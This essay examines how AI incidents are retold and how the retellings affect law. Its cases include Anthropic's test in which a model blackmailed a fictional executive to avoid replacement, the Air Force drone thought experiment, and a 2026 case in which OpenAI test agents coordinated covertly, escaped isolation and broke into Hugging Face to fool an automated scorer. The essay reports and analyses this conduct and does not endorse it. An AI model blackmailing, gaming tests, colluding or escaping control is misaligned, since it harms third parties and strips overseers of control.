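Arizona's governor acted before the facts were known, suspending Uber's tests eight days after the crash and citing a police video. Federal officials had the facts by November 2019, when the board's chairman testified to a Senate committee the day after the board adopted its findings. The board wanted federal regulators to require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars. The regulators kept the assessments voluntary, though in 2021 they ordered companies to report crashes. Federal officials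 had an accurate account but did less than the investigators wanted, which is a different failure from legislating on a false story.

Few AI incidents have such a detailed record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the official reports on this crash allowed the researcher Carl Macrae to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, have had no such investigation.

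### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often after wrongly treating them as fraudsters. Many fell deep into debt. Outside the Netherlands, people often remember this as something an algorithm did.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials then checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had unlawfully used Dutch citizenship as a factor. The model only helped to choose whom to check and didn't determine how much anybody owed.

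A parliamentary committee spread the blame much more widely in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The tax authority had applied the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove a payment of a few hundred euros might have to return a whole year's benefit, sometimes more than €10,000. Parliament had passed that law without an exception for hardship. Ministers had demanded tough action on fraud, and the highest administrative court had upheld this strict interpretation of the law until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

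An earlier scandal had contributed to that toughness. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, mainly for rent and health insurance. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority set up a special fraud team, which later pursued parents who used suspected childcare agencies. A vivid story about one kind of fraud thus helped cause the harsh treatment of people who had nothing to do with it. This is better evidence that remembered incidents can harm policy than anything in the later retelling of the childcare benefits scandal.

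Someone who blames the algorithm will want governments to audit the algorithms they use. Audits would have been useful, because the discrimination was real, but officials would have applied the same repayment rule to a parent they had picked at random. Dutch politicians addressed both causes. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it gave the data protection authority a coordinating role in supervising them.

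The algorithm received more attention at the European level. In 2022, members of the European Parliament submitted a question about the scandal with "institutional racism and algorithms" in its title. The European Commission had already classed AI systems that judge eligibility for public benefits as high-risk in its draft AI Act of April 2021. The scandal can explain at most part of that rule, because the Commission had published its plans for AI regulation in February 2020 and the committee's report appeared only four months before the draft.

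### The Air Force drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator could refuse permission to strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for getting in the way. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

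The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary that presented this as a simulated test. News sites around the world reported it in early June, and some versions on social media dropped the word "simulated". The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added the correction to its page.

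Studies of collective memory have found that groups rarely make up an event entirely, and nobody seems to have set out to do so here. A speaker chose words carelessly, a respected organisation wrote them down, and readers already knew the plot from films. Schudson used the term "convention" for this tendency to fit the past into familiar forms.

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible even though no one had tested it. This is reasonable because researchers have documented many simpler AI systems that found unwanted ways to score points. The general concern is therefore still valid after the correction, but there is no longer evidence that the Air Force had built such a drone. The correction came quickly, and no law clearly relies on the false version.

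### Anthropic's blackmail test

In written testimony to a US House committee in June 2025, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test of the company's Claude Opus 4 model. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark added that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly.

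Fortune (2025) explained that the testers had left the model only two options, accepting its replacement or trying blackmail, and called the test "highly contrived". According to Anthropic's safety report, the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. But in one version of the scenario it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even though the new system shared its values, according to the scenario's emails.

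NDTV later wrote that Claude "went rogue" and planned to murder an engineer, although a summary above the article mentioned fictional emails and stress tests. The murder claim came from a second constructed scenario, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave a fictional executive to die.

Politicians were more careful than the NDTV headline, but not entirely accurate:

- In the June 2025 House hearing, Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail "the chief engineer". This comes from a summary quoted by thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.
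- On 8 January 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament, Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords about "an experiment" in which an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail its "managing engineer". Goldsmith called for a ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it.
- Three weeks later, Hansard (2026) has the Bishop of Hereford telling the Lords that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers. The bishop was arguing for an international moratorium.

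All three speakers said that this was a test, but they left out that the person the model threatened was fictional. The bishop also called an ordinary commercial model "super AI", which exaggerates its capability and implies that the technology the moratorium would stop already exists. Baroness Neville-Jones said in the same debate that an AI program had "escaped autonomously on to the internet". She did not name the program or give a date, so the claim is very hard to check.

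Campaigners may have influenced which examples the speakers chose. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, the peers who opened the two debates, both thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. Nothing in the debates shows that ControlAI supplied the blackmail example. Speakers also drew on films. Lord Fairfax cited *Ex Machina* as a story in which an AI prevents people from pulling the plug, and a congressman opened his remarks at the American hearing with a clip from *The Matrix*. The chairman had introduced that hearing as one about competition with China (House Select Committee, 2025).

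People can also distort the test by dismissing it as role-play. In a follow-up study, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model's written statements about its situation are an imperfect guide to how it reached a decision, but the difference is evidence against the idea that it was just role-playing.

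Neither Lords debate could change the law, because peers hold such debates to question ministers and do not vote at the end. The speeches show that legislators had heard the story, but they are not evidence that it affected legislation.

### What the five cases can support

Independent investigators examined the Uber crash and the Dutch scandal. The popular version of each describes a real event but reduces several causes to one. The Facebook, Air Force and Anthropic stories had no outside investigation, and their most dramatic versions misrepresent what kind of event took place. They describe Facebook's training adjustment as an emergency, the Air Force thought experiment as a test, and the fictional victim in the Anthropic story as a real engineer.

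The investigations are only one possible explanation for this difference. Where someone had died or thousands of families had been ruined, there were victims, witnesses and court files, so people could hardly mistake what kind of event had taken place. The other three stories had no victims for investigators to interview. The Anthropic case also suggests that a detailed account from the company may help, since the politicians who cited it remembered that it was a test. But Facebook had also published a detailed paper, and the shutdown story spread anyway.

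Like the older disasters, these five cases show that distortion happens but not how often, because they are well known partly for having been retold badly. Even if a researcher had picked five incidents at random and found distortion in every one, the true share of incidents that are distorted could be as low as 55%, because at that rate all five would still be distorted about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

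Public discussion of an event can also change because new people join it, rather than because memories become distorted. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about the launch of ChatGPT and found that the discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined later, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. The Facebook story may likewise have become more alarming in July 2017 because tabloids started covering it.

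The five cases only partly support the fourth premise. Retellings departed from the record in ways that could change which remedy people want. Officials sometimes repeated these false versions, but none of the cases led to a law clearly based on one.

### Incidents as a source of AI rules

Comparing many incidents and rules might reveal an influence that single cases do not show. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) begins with older industries in which investigated accidents led to specific rules. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production. The international aviation agency based its English tests for pilots and controllers on seven accidents that had killed 1,460 people.

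Lupo then compares the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act with public databases of AI incidents and finds only a partial match. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 8.7% of the incidents in one database but were not on the draft's list of high-risk systems. In another database, only 11 incidents, or 5.6% of those in government, involved the justice system, yet the draft strictly regulated several uses of AI by courts.

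These gaps don't show that lawmakers were following a distorted memory. The EU regulates vehicle safety under separate laws, and few courts were using AI at the time. Strict regulation of a rare use can also be sensible if a mistake could send someone to prison. The databases draw on news coverage, so they are a poor measure of how often AI fails.

Lupo thinks publicity about COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, may have encouraged the Commission to include such systems, but calls this influence only plausible and says the study could not measure it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of discriminating against Black defendants, having found that those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance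 of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, but the popular version usually includes only ProPublica's finding. A strict rule for such programs would be defensible on either account.

Richards and colleagues studied what happens after an incident by analysing 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 news reports attached to them. The database's editors had labelled 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the organisations responsible. Only five were official statements that those organisations had volunteered. Most of the others recorded what victims, parents, politicians or journalists had said, or what a company had said when asked.

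Richards and colleagues found the strongest demand for laws after incidents where nobody could identify who had built or used the system. Stone's theory of causal stories would suggest the opposite, that demand is strongest when people have a culprit to blame. Incidents with no known culprit made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. From these shares, about 15% of incidents with no known culprit drew a response, compared with 4% of the rest. The comparison is rough because the editors began labelling responses only in 2023, when deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) were becoming common, and deepfakes account for 80% of the incidents with no known culprit.

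In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of more than 30 girls. The police recovered no images, so the incident remained poorly documented. Parents and one of the girls still pressed for new laws, New Jersey politicians promised to draft one, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The missing evidence barely weakened the case for a law, because similar images were undoubtedly appearing elsewhere.

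But the debate did settle on a particular cause. Richards and colleagues note that lawmakers focused almost entirely on punishing people who make or share the images, and paid little attention to social media companies that let people post them anonymously. In Stone's terms, lawmakers told a story of intent and neglected the system that made the culprits hard to find. Attention was similarly selective after the Tempe crash, and such selectiveness may influence AI law more often than falsehoods do.

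### AI systems as retellers

People increasingly ask chatbots about past events, so chatbots may now influence which version of an incident people remember. In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI systems can post, appeared to ask for private channels that humans could not read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the models behind these agents had learned from science fiction and ordinary people's messages, both of which contain such requests. Batra suspected that the models had also learned from news coverage of the Facebook experiment.

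No one has traced the Moltbook posts to that coverage. A researcher checked three widely shared screenshots and found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. The security firm Wiz found that a Moltbook database had exposed 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Kahn argues that the security failures mattered more than the supposed conspiracy.

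Experiments show that language models change stories in some of the same ways people do. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield repeated five earlier studies of retelling, with ChatGPT in place of the human participants. They had it summarise a text, then summarise its own summary, and so on. Like the people in the original studies, it tended to keep negative and threatening information, gossip and details that fitted gender stereotypes.

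Jérémy Perez and colleagues later ran longer chains with several models. The texts drifted towards certain levels of positivity and toxicity, and drifted more when the instructions gave the model more freedom. Stories changed more when a model was asked to continue them than when it was asked to paraphrase them. In 2025 Amr Mohamed and colleagues had models translate texts repeatedly between languages and found that errors built up, though tighter instructions and less random settings reduced them.

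Chatbots also make mistakes when they describe the news. In a study published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. They found a significant problem in 45% and a major inaccuracy in 20%, including invented details and outdated information. Companies have since replaced those models, and the questions mostly concerned current events, so the figures don't measure how well today's systems recount an incident from 2017.

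Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model discuss conspiracy theories with about 2,000 Americans who believed them, and instructed it to change their minds with evidence. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In another experiment that year, people who answered a chatbot's misleading questions about a video of a robbery formed about three times as many false memories as people who answered no questions. A chatbot's effect on beliefs and memories seems to depend heavily on what its designers ask it to do.

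Apparently, no one has published an experiment that passes the record of an AI incident through a chain of language models, so applying these results to AI incidents is an inference. Chatbots may matter most because so many people use the same few models. A popular one could give millions of people the same error, as *Time* did with the Cuyahoga photograph. But a chatbot that searches the web can also open the original report, which helped people get the facts right in the nuclear energy experiment.

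Researchers could test this by having several models retell the safety board's report on the Tempe crash in turn, with and without access to the original. At each step, the researchers could ask what caused Herzberg's death and what would have prevented it.

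## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach and the laws proposed after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, members of Congress were citing the breach to support new bills. The companies, outside investigators and legislators all published dated accounts, so researchers can compare retellings with the record while public memory of the breach is still forming.

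### What happened between May and July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem to May, when agents in training were given tasks they could not complete. Some began leaving notes for one another in shared software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around then.

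On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared software. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

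Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator control of one group of servers. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about separate activity on its own network. It told the public on 21 July, more than a week after the attack ended and about eight weeks after the internal team had seen the first warning signs.

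The figures that people now repeat come from two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had made, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in. Each agent was a separate run of one of a few models, so the 700 agents were not 700 different AI systems. The totals are estimates, because the investigators looked mainly at one week, on terms agreed with OpenAI, and had to analyse the transcripts with AI tools that were often unreliable.

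### Why the agents attacked

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". News reports and members of Congress repeated this. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but they believed that the scorer would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

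The most common error about the breach therefore began in OpenAI's own preliminary statement, and careful reporters repeated it. Forlini (2026) reported the correction in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* on the day the investigators published it. The older version is partly right, because OpenAI's August report still describes agents looking for solutions on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues write only about the main motive.

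The error has little effect on which law people would want, since both versions describe cheating. It matters more to people who design tests, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### "Security incident", "rogue" and "historic inflection point"

OpenAI called the event a "security incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. This wording implies that the models' single-mindedness and a software flaw caused the breach, and that the remedy is better containment, which a company can provide without a new law. Before it knew the source of the breach, Hugging Face concluded that defenders need capable AI models they can run themselves, which is the kind of model it hosts. Both accounts were broadly accurate, and each suggested a remedy that suited the company giving it.

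Journalists described the incident in stronger words than OpenAI had. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed that one of its systems had "gone rogue", but OpenAI's statement did not use that phrase. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) described an admission that the models "went out of control in an 'unprecedented' way". OpenAI had called the cyber incident "unprecedented" and had stressed the models' capabilities. The BBC kept the striking word but changed its meaning, as happened in the chains of medical summaries described earlier.

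Whether "rogue" distorts the record depends on what people take it to mean. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their task. The breach also fits the definition of a control incident that US agencies published in October. But "rogue" can suggest that the agents disobeyed an explicit order, and outsiders can't check whether they did because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI left the agents' instructions out of its report. Calling the agents rogue also attributes the breach entirely to them and leaves out OpenAI's decisions to run the test with reduced safeguards and to continue after the June alert.

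Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote that a model had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The agents did escape from an isolated test environment, but "guardrails" usually means the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI had deliberately removed many of those.

Campaign groups put more of the blame on people. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a letter that dozens of other groups also signed, calls the breach a "historic inflection point". The groups blame OpenAI's decisions about the test and the lack of binding federal rules, and ask for an investigation and stronger laws. They are right that OpenAI designed the test and controlled its safeguards. However, they misname an earlier case, writing that hackers had used Anthropic's models in "the GTIG cyber campaign". GTIG is Google's threat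 intelligence group. They probably meant GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group of hackers it exposed in 2025.

Twenty-nine House Democrats combined the two explanations in a letter to OpenAI dated 10 August, writing of a "rogue AI model" and of "potential negligence" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They devoted most of the letter to 23 numbered questions about dates, monitoring, earlier warnings and the agents' instructions, and asked OpenAI to release the logs. Unlike the Congress that Roberta Romano criticises, these members were asking for the facts, although they also called for federal rules.

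Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI in September about a "rogue operation" in which agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves for the wider effort. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) had already reported that the agents "sacrificed their own". Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined experiments which might make them fail their own test, so that other agents could learn from the result. The behaviour is remarkable, but these agents were risking a test score. Readers who don't know this may take "sacrifice" to mean something closer to dying for a cause.

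People compared the breach to film plots, as they had with the imaginary Air Force drone. One reader commented under Hugging Face's announcement that it was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another suggested the third film instead. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared a printout of the company's later 23-page report to a "Sci-Fi novel".

Milder accounts also circulated. The programmer Willison called the breach an "accidental cyber-attack". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wrote that the 17,600 recovered agent actions "do not make a rogue AI" and distinguished what the models did from what the systems around them allowed. That distinction is useful, but a reader who remembers only the heading may conclude that nothing important happened.

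### The Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. The breach therefore can't have given the sponsors the idea, although it helped them promote the bill and makes the bill look like a response.

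The sponsors also said that the Commerce Department had used export law in June to shut down two Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware. The department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic then suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The sponsors' account leaves out Anthropic's decision, which makes it look as if the government had already switched off an AI model for the whole public.

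The bill is poorly suited to breaches like this one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The breach began in a structured test, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would probably not trigger the bill's emergency power. A lawyer could argue, however, that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test.

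Even without the exclusion, a kill switch would have helped little, because OpenAI could stop the test but didn't know it needed to. It halted the ExploitGym runs soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. It didn't find and shut down the last active copy from the prototype's model family until 29 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A duty to maintain a reliable switch might have sped up this clean-up.

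The bill therefore fits the story of an unstoppable machine better than it fits the record. But it isn't a clear case of a mismatched remedy, because its sponsors chose the remedy before they heard of the breach. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

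### Testing, audits and liability

Some senators used the breach to support plans for government testing that predated it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed shortly before OpenAI's disclosure that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. He said afterwards that the breach was "precisely why" this was necessary. Blumenthal cited the breach in support of his 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes as a testing programme within the Department of Energy.

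The breach happened during a test of a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a requirement to test models before release would have done little to prevent it. Government testers can run into the same problem. The House Democrats' letter mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported two unauthorized actions by agents during its own cybersecurity tests, involving real outside accounts and services. Rules on how to conduct dangerous tests would address these incidents better than a requirement to conduct more tests.

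Independent security audits come closer to addressing the breach. Reuters reported that six House members from both parties proposed them on 23 July, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors. An auditor might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents shared software through which they could communicate. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that also covers audits and incident reporting, would have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no revised bill had appeared by the end of the month.

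The case for liability rests on the view that OpenAI was careless. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September. He held a hearing on 30 September, then announced an AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that the bill would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking. The senators had not introduced it as of the start of October.

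Existing computer-crime law is mainly aimed at people who break in on purpose. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that an executive order in June had already directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to do so. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack, so a law on developers' responsibility would fill a gap. It would also be relevant to the decision of 27 June, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has more reason to stop a suspicious test. Such a law could also make companies less willing to publish reports as detailed as OpenAI's.

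Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at the hearing that Congress let victims sue the developers and deployers of agents that carry out cyberattacks. Such a law would have covered this breach. He also suggested strict liability for deaths and serious injuries, which would not have applied because the breach physically harmed nobody.

### The superintelligence ban and the White House task force

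In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

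A pause that began early enough would have prevented the breach, because the prototype would not have existed. Any ban that stopped the prototype from being built would have done the same, so this doesn't show that the proposed pause addresses the causes. Sanders's argument is mainly about future systems, but the breach supports one part of it, because a leading developer lost control of its agents for days without knowing. The record of the breach isn't enough to predict how dangerous a similar loss of control would be with a much stronger system.

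President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) shows that the task force was also meant to limit regulation of AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027, and that its first meeting discussed no new laws. The task force plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. Its first case was Anthropic's visa applications, so the Hugging Face breach was at most one reason for creating it.

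The task force works with a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), its leaders and the companies agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. One is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Early warnings and outside auditors both fit the record of the breach, but nothing compels a company to keep to the agreement. The government's own experts may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal AI safety centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

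### Matching the remedies to the documented causes

OpenAI's report attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that misled other agents. It calls the combination "rare and unexpected". Yet its own chronology shows agents facing impossible tasks and leaving one another notes in May. The list of causes also leaves out the choices people made, though OpenAI concedes elsewhere that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

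Two witnesses at Hawley's hearing suggested measures that address causes on this longer list. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and wanted the law to require monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted companies to disclose incident logs to third parties. The table lists the documented causes beside the proposals most likely to have made a difference.

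| Documented cause | Proposals that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Some tasks were impossible, and the models kept trying | Independent researchers inside the company |
| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could communicate and reach the internet | Independent security audits |
| OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products | Required monitoring; audits |
| Staff saw warning signs from May onwards but let testing continue | Disclosure of logs; early-warning system; liability |
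| Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses, and some users had exposed their credentials | None of the AI proposals; ordinary cybersecurity |

The Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban, the proposals with the most dramatic names, don't appear in the table. Most of the listed proposals are less vivid, and several are only suggestions or voluntary commitments. These might not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

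### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australians have a different incident to remember, an OpenAI agent's June 2026 breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The headline refers to a government plan for tighter control of AI, which had not become law at that stage.

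The American and Australian publics could draw opposite lessons about OpenAI in the same summer. In the United States, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, so the main complaint is that it noticed too late. In Australia, the obvious grievance is months of silence about a public service, similar to the grievance caused by the Soviet silence after Chernobyl.

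A duty to notify the government would answer that grievance, but it would address the underlying failure only if OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in June and waited to report it. If the company found out only in September, a notification deadline would have changed nothing, and better monitoring would have been more useful.

### What the polls can show

Americans were worried about AI after the breach, as they had been for years. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. In July 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

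Polls on the gravest risk, a threat to humanity's survival, found more concern in 2026 than in 2023. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% said that AI threatened humanity's future.

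Neither pair of polls can measure the effect of the breach, because the questions differ, the YouGov survey covered voters rather than all adults, and three years of other news separate the earlier polls from the later ones. None of the four polls included a question about what people thought had happened at Hugging Face. Someone very worried about AI could have an accurate idea of the breach or never have heard of it.

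### Possible later memories

There are records of what officials and journalists wrote in 2026, but any claim about what the public will remember in ten years is a forecast. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". That is also a forecast. Whether the breach serves as a warning depends partly on which version of it people remember.

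An exaggerated version might be that hundreds of AIs escaped from OpenAI, plotted against people and could not be stopped. The agents did escape and coordinate, but they were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped the runs soon after it understood the problem. People who remember the exaggerated version would probably favour shutdown powers and bans, and might overlook monitoring inside companies and the staff who let the test continue. By John Coffee's reasoning, such a crude law could still be better than none.

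Others may remember only that OpenAI was careless. They would want the company held liable and might think no other reform was necessary. This version leaves out the agents' unplanned cooperation, which could surprise a careful company too.

Separate incidents could also merge in public memory, as two fires on the Cuyahoga did. People might confuse the months of silence about the Medicare incident with the more famous breach, and wrongly remember that OpenAI hid the Hugging Face attack until September. This mistake would strengthen support for notification deadlines in the United States, although the documented problem there was late detection.

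In a version that plays down the breach, some bots cheated on a test after OpenAI had turned off the safety features, but they did no harm. Most of this is close to the truth. OpenAI found that the settings it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but much less so about laboratories, where companies run their newest models without those protections. Lawmakers who remembered the breach this way would see little reason to regulate internal testing, and the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured tests would seem sensible to them.

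## What AI incident records keep and what they miss

Readers in ten years will be able to check any claim that OpenAI hid the Hugging Face attack until September, because the companies and outside investigators published dated accounts. Few AI incidents are documented in such detail. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database because intelligent systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies kept making the same mistakes. McGregor credits much of aviation's safety to the industry's practice of archiving and analysing past failures.

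### Three public collections

The three main publicly searchable collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Sidhu and colleagues compare where each collection gets its entries and what it accepts.

| Collection | Source of entries | What counts |
|---|---|---|
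| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly of news reports | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | A sudden event that has become public, amounts to something like a crisis or serious disruption, and did harm or could have done |
| OECD monitor | Reputable news media | Actual harm; potential dangers go in separately as hazards |

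Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time. The AI Incident Database would accept this as a near harm, while the OECD would call it a hazard rather than an incident. AIAAIC would include it only if it became public and caused something like an emergency. A researcher counting medical incidents could therefore get three different totals even if no one made a mistake.

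The collections also differ from ordinary statistics because one entry can cover a single case or thousands. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on OpenAI's own figures for its users. The composites account for nearly all of the increase in cases. Entries rose sixfold and estimated cases at least five thousandfold, but neither figure reliably measures how much more often chatbots did harm.

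### Six filters

An event has to pass six filters to enter one of these collections. Someone must detect it, trace it to an AI system, record the evidence and disclose it to outsiders. A journalist or database editor must then pick it up, and it must fit the definition in use. Even if 80% of events passed each filter, independently of the others, only about a quarter would pass all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

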